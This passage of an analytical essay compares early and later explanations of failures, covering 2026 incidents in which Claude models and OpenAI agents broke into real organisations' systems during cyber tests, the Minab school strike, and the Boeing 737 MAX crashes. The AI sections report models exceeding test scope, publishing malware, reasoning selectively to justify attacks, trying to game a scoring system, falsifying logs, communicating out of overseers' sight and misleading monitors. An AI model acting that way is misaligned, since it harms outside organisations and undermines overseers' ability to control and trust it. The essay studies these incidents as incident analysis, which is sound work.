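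Missing reports would still distort the sample. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites an ICAO assembly working paper that found that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. Researchers should therefore compare accidents with and without a published final report. They should also analyse company postmortems separately from independent investigations.

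Researchers should then select the coverage by a fixed rule, such as taking every public statement by officials and the operator in the first seven days, plus the first few articles from a set list of news outlets. They would need archived copies, since websites change their articles, and should count stories based on the same press release as one account. A program like FAIL could collect much of this material if it kept early and late articles apart.

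To limit hindsight bias, one team should list the claims in the early coverage without knowing the outcome, while another lists the final investigation's findings without seeing the coverage. A third team would match the two lists. Team members will recognise famous cases, so they should record which ones they recognise, and the researchers should check whether this changes the scores. The scoring should also separate firm claims from guesses that the speaker called preliminary.

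At least two people should score each case and report how often they agree. The two analysts on the FAIL project needed six rounds of revising their definitions before they agreed on about 81 per cent of their multiple-choice answers.

Automatic scoring would need particular care, because measures that reward shared words can give a high score to an answer that repeats the visible effect of a failure but misses its cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models explain cloud failures, describes a model's answer that correctly identified failed file uploads but missed the configuration change that caused them.

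Researchers would need about 96 independent failures to estimate an error rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to estimate it to within 5 points. They should also compare first explanations with a simple guess, such as always blaming a configuration error. *Cloud Uptime Archive* found that configuration errors were the most common cause of cloud failures, so someone who always made that guess would sometimes be right without looking at any evidence. If officials and reporters were right no more often than that, their explanations would add little, whatever their error rate.

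## First accounts and later reviews of AI incidents

Few failures of AI systems lead to an independent final report, so early explanations of them can seldom be checked against one. In three cases from 2026, the public explanation changed enough within weeks or months to allow a comparison between earlier and later accounts. Two involved AI agents that broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and the third was a military strike on a school. None of the three has a final report, so the later accounts are only a provisional standard for judging the earlier ones.

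Much of the debate about the first two cases concerns *misalignment*, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers or users did not intend. Much of the evidence comes from the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a task.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into another company. Within a day it found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built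 the exercises had left the connection open. The models found real organisations online and broke into their systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran.

Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model and carries out its actions. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company.

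Anthropic withdrew this reading on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. By 1 September, the company had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, citing uncertainty after the incidents.

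The operational failure remained a contributing cause. Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it no longer thought the open connection excused what the models did online.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an outside body, support the change. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain those runs.

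The July account was also wrong about the number of incidents. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs with the help of an AI agent, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company found them in August while collecting material for METR, which independently evaluates AI models. The runs included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, about three months before the earliest incident in the July account.

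Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

### Why the first account was wrong

Anthropic attributes both mistakes to haste. It writes that wanting to disclose the incidents promptly had limited its first analysis, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

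Haste is a good explanation for the missed records, because a thorough search takes time, but a weaker one for the mistake about belief. Writing "Claude stated" instead of "Claude believed" would have taken no longer, and Anthropic already had evidence against its own interpretation. Its July account reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company's systems and continued the attack, and that Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" before persuading itself that the internet was simulated.

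The first account also suited Anthropic, since a company can close an open connection more easily than it can change a model's disposition. But self-interest cannot fully explain why Anthropic gave that account, because it found the incidents itself, announced them and then published the correction. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

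The facts in Anthropic's first account held up better than its interpretation, as with the leaks from accident investigations. AT&T and CrowdStrike correctly blamed themselves. Anthropic also correctly blamed its own testing arrangements, but its account differs from theirs because it drew attention away from the company's models.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to records and staff. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, a period that would have ended in early November if it began when Anthropic announced it. METR does not appear to have published a report on the incidents by 5 December. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic that readers could mistake for that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's risk report as evidence.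 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research.

The finding of misalignment deserves a grade of "fair". The evidence supports it, but so far only the company that made the models has published an analysis of these four incidents.

### Testing what a model believed

Suppose a model attacks a company and writes that the company is only a simulation. If that belief is the reason for the attack, then strong evidence that the company is real should make the attack less likely. Investigators cannot put a person back in the same moment with different evidence, but they can do this with a model. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in this way:

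1. Researchers cut off the record of the original run just before the model committed itself to publishing the malicious package.
2. They edited the most recent information in front of it, so that its surroundings looked either more real or more obviously simulated.
3. They let the model continue from there many times, and used another model to classify what it wrote and did.

Without any edits, the model wrote in about 11 per cent of reruns that its target might be real. Adding the evidence that the target was real raised this to 88 per cent. But the model took the harmful step in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without that evidence, so its stated belief probably did not determine its actions.

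The model's belief about whether the target was real still mattered. The possibility that it was real had not stopped the attack, but when the researchers added a line stating clearly that the target was on the public internet and not part of the exercise, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

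Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

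The comparison resembles Fischhoff's hindsight experiments, in which only some readers knew the outcome. But the comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not seen the instruction that there was no internet access. A model that had read this instruction had good reason to doubt the first signs that the internet was real.

A calculation shows how long the model could reasonably have doubted that it was on the real internet. Suppose the instruction made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new clue was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent clues, the odds would be 128 (2⁷) to 99 in favour of the real internet. The run lasted more than 1,800 actions. The clues were not fully independent, because an elaborate simulation would produce many of them together,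 but the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

Another experiment points to a cause that the model never mentioned. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps since. The researchers suspect that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum.

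These experiments have limits. Each rerun began with a record in which the model had already behaved badly, which may have encouraged further bad behavior. The researchers relied heavily on other models to classify the results, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Tools designed to translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak signs of unspoken doubt about the simulation, but these tools can produce false descriptions. Anthropic did not find evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was dishonest.

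### Three models with different explanations

Reruns also undermined the most hopeful part of the July account. The newest model, an internal research model, had stopped attacking when it recognised that its target was a real company. Anthropic restarted it from that point many times and let it take up to ten further actions. It stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns, so the good outcome in the July account may have been luck.

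If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping the attack in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked instead, a model that continued once might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The research model had begun looking elsewhere only after the exercise automatically shut down its intended target. When the researchers rewrote its instructions to let it end a broken task without a penalty, it ended the task every time within four steps of discovering that the target was gone. The lack of a penalty-free way to stop was therefore probably a contributing cause, along with the open connection and the model's biased reasoning.

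Opus 4.7's behaviour has a different explanation. The model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Telling it that the company was real would therefore not have corrected its mistake. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

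### Hugging Face and the unknown agent

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) published the first account of its part in the incident on 21 July. It added updates a week later and published a much fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

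| Date | Public account | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face: an AI agent broke in | Disclosed the attack, without a public link to OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI: its own models did it during a test, to obtain test solutions | Identified the source and gave a motive |
| 28 July | OpenAI: the models also used accounts on four other services | Widened the known effects |
| 26 August | OpenAI: a team had seen warning signs in late May | Added missed warnings and poor escalation |

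OpenAI at first thought it might be a victim of the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity prompted an internal investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

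The finding that OpenAI's models carried out the attack is well supported, because Hugging Face had its own records and OpenAI had every reason to deny responsibility if it could. The public learned who was responsible within five days.

The first account was less accurate about the models and the test environment. It named the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Outside investigators later estimated that this prototype accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. The July account also described the test environment as "highly isolated", but OpenAI wrote in August that agents had already gained unintended internet access in May.

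Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The most instructive came on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased messages the agents had been exchanging through it. One team had noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about them or understand their significance. The repair dealt with the outage but did not address what the agents were doing, and by 8 July, after OpenAI had restarted its tests, they had found another way to communicate.

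OpenAI monitored the chain of thought of many other models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor from June might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour.

### What the agents were looking for

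The most common explanation of the attack was that the models were trying to cheat on their test, ExploitGym, by finding the answers. On 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents wanted to find out how the automatic scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, but they thought the system would also check how they had obtained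 it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, calls the attack an "offshoot" of this wider effort to cheat.

The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The press account reported a real motive but omitted the main one. METR used an AI model to classify the aims of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring system or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, which could also have contained clues about scoring. The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully, so the numbers are better evidence that most agents had several aims than of exactly how common each aim was.

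In its August account, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also said that agents continued the attack days after they had found the right answers, because of their ideas about the scoring. The two explanations may apply to different stages, since some agents had searched for solutions before the attack grew.

The difference affects what OpenAI needs to fix. Hiding the answers more securely would not have stopped agents that already had them. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might have worked better. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. According to METR, the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Impossible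 tasks are a likely contributing cause, much as a missing target was for Anthropic's research model, but OpenAI did not mention them in July.

The finding about motive also deserves a grade of "fair". METR saw most of the relevant messages, and OpenAI partly agrees with the finding. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which so far only OpenAI has explained.

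### A model's words as evidence

In older failures, investigators had to infer what a machine was doing from its outputs and records. An AI model also writes down reasons for its actions, which can look like an explanation of the failure's cause. These reasons are evidence, but investigators need to test them as they would a witness's statement.

The two test cases suggest that a model's admissions are more useful as evidence than its excuses. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were cheating or acting outside their task. According to OpenAI, one wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized". Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that nothing it touched was real, which would have excused its actions. An admission that matches what the model then did is fairly good evidence that it had recognised the problem. An excuse needs a separate test, because the model may produce it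 to justify what it is already doing.

A model's bad justification can mislead automated monitors too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated.

Asking a model about its actions afterwards is also inconclusive. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might be harming anyone. It admitted they might be in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when researchers promised that its operators would not read the reply. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

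Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions more than its newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The mistake in July was to treat the chain of thought as proof of what the model believed, even though its actions gave reasons for doubt.

### Records too long for people to read

Investigators can listen to a two-hour cockpit recording many times, but the records of the Hugging Face attack included more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, along with about 1,300 transcripts of their work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR searched these records using about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free.

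The AI analysts made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

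The researchers' own understanding changed as they saw more transcripts. On their first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit, they learned from a much broader set of transcripts that it was an agent's name. If they had published a report after the first visit, they could have described the agents' organisation wrongly, even though they were independent and had genuine records.

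In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents falsified the log to show a different action from the one they took. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring system, not human investigators. The researchers could not rule out subtler changes. By comparison, the Therac-25 recorded too little information to explain its overdoses, but it did not falsify its records.

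Records held by another organisation are therefore valuable for checking a company's account. Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's report, with specific code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's incidents were harder to check this way, because neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

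Even when outsiders have independent records of an attack, they usually depend on the developer for the model's reasoning and the chance to rerun it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the research model most responsible, so METR could not question or rerun it. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of test that changed Anthropic's explanation. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them. Those motives are much harder to determine when investigators can read the model's reasoning but cannot rerun it.

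### The Minab school strike

The third case has even less public evidence. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Many people first suspected AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir military system that uses AI, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials then pointed to outdated intelligence, which seemed to shift the blame from the software to people.

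The later explanation is plausible because an old database entry can mislead military planners whether or not they use AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But the lack of public evidence is weak support for that position while the military has not published its records. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

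Those findings would need to show what the system displayed about the school, how old that information was, whether software had proposed the target or only passed on a person's choice, and what checks people made before approving it. None of this follows from the words "outdated intelligence", which describe a fault in the information but not why nobody caught it.

Blaming only human error may be as incomplete as blaming only AI. If software displays old records the same way as new ones, it makes a human mistake harder to notice. Speed may matter too. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. People working in parallel could spend longer than that on each target, but a faster process can still leave less time for checking. If a slower process would probably have exposed the error, speed was a contributing cause even if the software worked as intended.

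The press accounts in Newsweek, which cite US officials, mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, so they do not blame people alone. Over-reliance involves both a person and a machine, as it did in the Uber crash in Tempe. The argument over Kiro treats human and machine causes as alternatives, but a tool's action and a person's decision about permissions can both contribute to one failure.

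Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. In the test cases, by contrast, the developers held most of the evidence. The role of AI in the strike remains undetermined.

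## Acting before the investigation ends

People who run aircraft, power grids or software cannot always wait for a final report, because the same fault may cause another failure first. Regulators faced this problem after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Within nine days, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had publicly described the hazard that investigators confirmed a year later. Their explanation was largely right, but the action they took did not prevent a second crash in March 2019.

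### One sensor and a repeating command

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and these changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, the company added MCAS, short for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It could *trim* the aircraft, which means tilting the horizontal surface on the tail, so that the nose went down without a push on the controls. The aircraft had two sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading could start a cycle:

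1. The sensor reports far too high an angle while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. MCAS trims the nose down for up to ten seconds.
3. The pilot trims it back up with electric switches.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS starts again, because the reading is still too high.
5. The cycle continues until the pilot sets two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and trims by turning a wheel by hand.

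If a pilot reverses only nine tenths of each MCAS movement of the tail, after 20 cycles the tail is still displaced by two full commands. In 2016 a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but otherwise saw no safety problem. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the email.

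### Lion Air 610

The first wrong explanation came before the crash. On 28 October 2018 the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor. The captain noticed that the aircraft trimmed its nose down whenever the copilot stopped trimming. About eight minutes after take-off, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the crew flew the rest of the way without electric trim.

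In a report to the airline, the captain suspected that a different function, the speed trim system, had run the wrong way because of a difference in airspeed readings. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report by Indonesia's accident investigators, quotes this message. In the maintenance log, the captain entered only the conflicting speeds and altitudes and a warning light. An engineer flushed the air-data equipment, cleaned an electrical plug and found no further problem in ground tests, leaving the faulty sensor on the aircraft.

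The next morning another crew took off in it as Lion Air flight 610. The two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees. The automatic trim began when the crew retracted the flaps, stopped when they extended them, and began again when they retracted them a second time. The crew tried to counteract it for about six and a half minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

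Negroni recounts that, within hours, people online had noticed the aircraft's erratic climb and learned that it had just come out of maintenance. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to respond to uncommanded nose-down trim with the existing runaway stabiliser procedure. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) made this mandatory the next day. The FAA gave airlines three days to change their manuals and called the measure "interim action".

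Neither document named MCAS. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it, because in 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA had named MCAS in a draft of the directive and then removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, told the committee that officials had feared an unfamiliar name would confuse crews in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, and newspapers reported on it within two days. By 24 November, Fortune (2018) had reported that the false sensor data had apparently activated it.

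KNKT published the main recorder data on 28 November and, as is normal in a preliminary report, drew no conclusions. In its two recommendations, it asked Lion Air to make sure crews abandoned a flight when the aircraft was not airworthy, and to keep accurate paperwork, because the weight sheet had listed five flight attendants instead of six. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) quotes investigator Nurcahyo Utomo on the automatic trim: "We still don't know yet, if it contributed or not".

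In late December, people familiar with the inquiry told reporters that mechanics had failed to calibrate the replacement sensor properly when they installed it. The final report of 25 October 2019 found that the sensor was wrongly calibrated, but traced the error to an earlier repair. KNKT could not establish whether Lion Air's mechanics had tested the sensor properly when they installed it.

According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the final report lists nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, the lack of guidance in the manuals, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. World of Aviation reprints the list. The bulletin and directive had already identified the trigger, a false reading, and shown that one sensor was enough to cause the danger, but they gave no sign that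 Boeing had misjudged the pilots' response.

### What people knew by the end of November

Fischhoff's experiments suggest that anyone who knows about the second crash will find the earlier warnings more obvious than they were. Listing only what each party knew by 30 November 2018 is a partial safeguard.

| Fact | Who knew by 30 November 2018 |
|---|---|
| One false reading could make the aircraft trim nose-down repeatedly | The public, from 7 November |
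| The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS | The public, from about 12 November |
| The cutout switches had stopped the trim on the previous flight | The public, from 28 November |
| In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing |
| The FAA's analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes unless Boeing changed MCAS | Probably nobody, since the FAA completed it on 3 December |
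| The sensor's calibration error dated from an earlier repair | Probably nobody |

The public facts were already strong evidence that MCAS had pushed the nose down. MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, and the unwanted trim had stopped and restarted as the crew moved them. On the previous flight, the captain had in effect tested this by switching the trim off, on and off again. The FAA could recognise a hazard without knowing how much MCAS had contributed to the crash, which, as Utomo rightly said, nobody yet knew.

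There was also reason to doubt that pilots would cope. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing had allowed pilots four seconds to respond to a false activation. The Denpasar crew responded by repeatedly trimming the nose back up, but they took about eight minutes to find the switches that ended the problem. The next crew apparently never used the switches, since the automatic trim continued until the recording stopped. Neither crew had seen Boeing's bulletin, so their difficulties do not prove that later crews would struggle, but they suggest that the FAA needed evidence before assuming that later crews would cope.

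These facts justified stronger action than a reminder about an existing procedure. The FAA could have named MCAS, explained why it kept restarting and required practice in a simulator. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the warning signs of an MCAS failure differ from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the problem harder to diagnose. She testified after the second crash, but her argument doesn't depend on evidence from it.

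The case for grounding the aircraft was weaker, at least given what the FAA knew. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had more reason to worry because it knew about its test pilot's slow response. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about that response.

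### The estimate of 15 crashes

The FAA's analysis of 3 December predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change MCAS. According to FlightGlobal, the analysis assumed that 1 per cent of crews would fail to follow the agency's directive successfully, so the prediction already included the directive's benefit. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) instead describes the prediction as the risk without the agency's intervention.

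The estimate of 15 crashes covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, so it is a weaker case for grounding than it may seem. If every aircraft flew for all 30 years, that would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). The FAA expected a software repair by July 2019. An average of 400 aircraft flying for eight months would total about 267 aircraft-years, which gives a 3 per cent chance of a crash before the repair. If each aircraft flew for only 15 years on average, the chance would be about 6 per cent.

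Officials who believed these numbers could reasonably have let the aircraft fly while Boeing repaired it. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to cope. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would rise to between about 24 and 43 per cent.

The FAA had little evidence for its assumption about how pilots would react. HSToday reports that the transport department's inspector general found that the agency's response followed its usual process, but that the agency lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, but this adds little support if both relied on the same assumption about pilots.

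On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after false sensor data again set off MCAS. Investigators later disagreed about the crew's part in the accident. The FAA's own figures implied only a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an MCAS crash in the four months since its directive. The crash therefore suggested that either the agency had badly underestimated the risk or the cause was different this time.

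The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020), after waiting three days. According to the inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, officials wanted more detailed data, and early information about the aircraft's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved. This was a better reason to doubt the cause than to keep the aircraft flying.

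### When a suspicion justifies action

A simple rule can help people decide how much evidence they need. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected cause is real, *B* the harm an action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the action. Act when

*p* × *B* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *B* shows that the action is worthwhile once *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *B*. The smaller *C* is compared with the harm the action prevents, the weaker the explanation can be and still justify acting. *C* should include any new danger the action creates, such as the risk that a hasty software change introduces another bug.

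Suppose an airline suspects a dangerous software fault in its fleet. If the fault is real, the airline expects it to cause $400 million of harm over the next 24 weeks, allowing for the chance that no accident happens. The airline can brief its pilots, which would prevent a quarter of the harm, or ground the fleet, which would prevent all of it. These numbers are invented.

| Action | Harm prevented if the fault is real | Cost | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
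|---|---|---|---|
| Brief the pilots | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| Ground the fleet for 24 weeks | $400 million | $240 million | 60% |

If the airline thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the fault is real, the briefing has an expected benefit of $20 million and costs $2 million. The airline should therefore brief its pilots, even though the suspected cause is probably wrong. Grounding has an expected benefit of $80 million but would cost $240 million.

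Now suppose that new recorder data raise the probability to 70 per cent. If the airline has already briefed its pilots, grounding would prevent only the remaining $300 million of harm, so its expected benefit would be $210 million, which is less than it costs. The probability would have to be at least 80 per cent to justify grounding. Without the briefing, grounding would prevent $400 million of harm, and its expected benefit of $280 million would exceed its cost.

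The FAA's decision also depended on how well its directive worked. Grounding would have prevented little further harm if the directive had already removed most of the danger, but far more if many crews would still fail. By December the FAA had good evidence that MCAS was dangerous but much weaker evidence that its directive worked. Simulator trials with ordinary airline crews could have tested the directive at a small fraction of the cost of a grounding.

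A costly action is also easier to justify if it can be taken in stages. Grounding the hypothetical fleet costs $10 million a week, so the airline could ground it for one week while engineers examine the recorder, then reconsider. If the suspicion proves false by then, the airline will have lost $10 million instead of $240 million.

People applying the rule have to guess the numbers, and those with an interest in the result may choose convenient ones. The rule is mainly useful for showing which guess matters most. For the MAX, that was the share of crews who would fail.

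### Precaution without blame

In the invented example, an explanation with a 20 per cent chance of being right justified briefing pilots, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing an engineer or accusing a pilot. It falls well short of the standard of proof in a civil case, let alone a criminal one. False accusations can ruin lives, as the Post Office's accusations against sub-postmasters did, while a mistaken briefing wastes some time.

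Deciding who was responsible can usually wait until the investigation ends, because the evidence will still matter then, but a hazard may kill someone in the meantime. In November 2018, the FAA had enough evidence to warn pilots about MCAS, but nobody could yet fairly divide responsibility among Boeing, the regulator, the repair shop, the airline and the crew.

Blaming someone early can also make a precaution seem unnecessary. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in February 2019 FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to its leaders as a "one-off" and focused on the pilots' mistakes. The committee was investigating the FAA and wrote with knowledge of the second crash, so its account of officials' attitudes deserves some caution. Even if the officials were right about the pilots, other crews could make the same mistakes in the same situation, so pilot error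 alone was not a reason to think the crash was a one-off.

### What a wrong explanation costs

If an organisation announces a cause and later withdraws it, the retracted explanation may still influence people's reasoning after they accept the correction (the *continued influence effect*). The decision rule leaves out this harm unless people deliberately include it.

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. According to one message, a closet near where the fire started had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Participants then read a correction saying the closet had been empty. Afterwards they answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many still referred to the paint and gas in their answers, even though they remembered the correction.

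Johnson and Seifert found that readers who saw the correction immediately relied on the paint and gas about as much as those who saw it later, even though they had had less time to build on the mistake. People who saw the same items mentioned without any suggestion that they explained the fire relied on them much less. This suggests that the false information persisted because it filled a gap in the story.

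In the most useful experiments, the correction also pointed to another cause by including evidence of arson. Readers then relied much less on the paint and gas to explain the fire. The arson evidence gave them another explanation to reason from, whereas learning only that the closet was empty left the fire unexplained.

Participants in these experiments had no stake in the fire and read about it for a few minutes, so the results may not carry over directly to a national news story. Two reviews of later research disagree about the size of the effect:

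- **Chan and colleagues.** In *Debunking* (2017), Man-pui Sally Chan, Christopher Jones and colleagues combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The influence that remained after a correction was large, with a *d* of 0.75 to 1.06. This measure gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations.
- **Walter and Tukachinsky.** Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). They found a correlation of only −0.05, where zero would mean that corrections had removed the effect entirely. That is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1.

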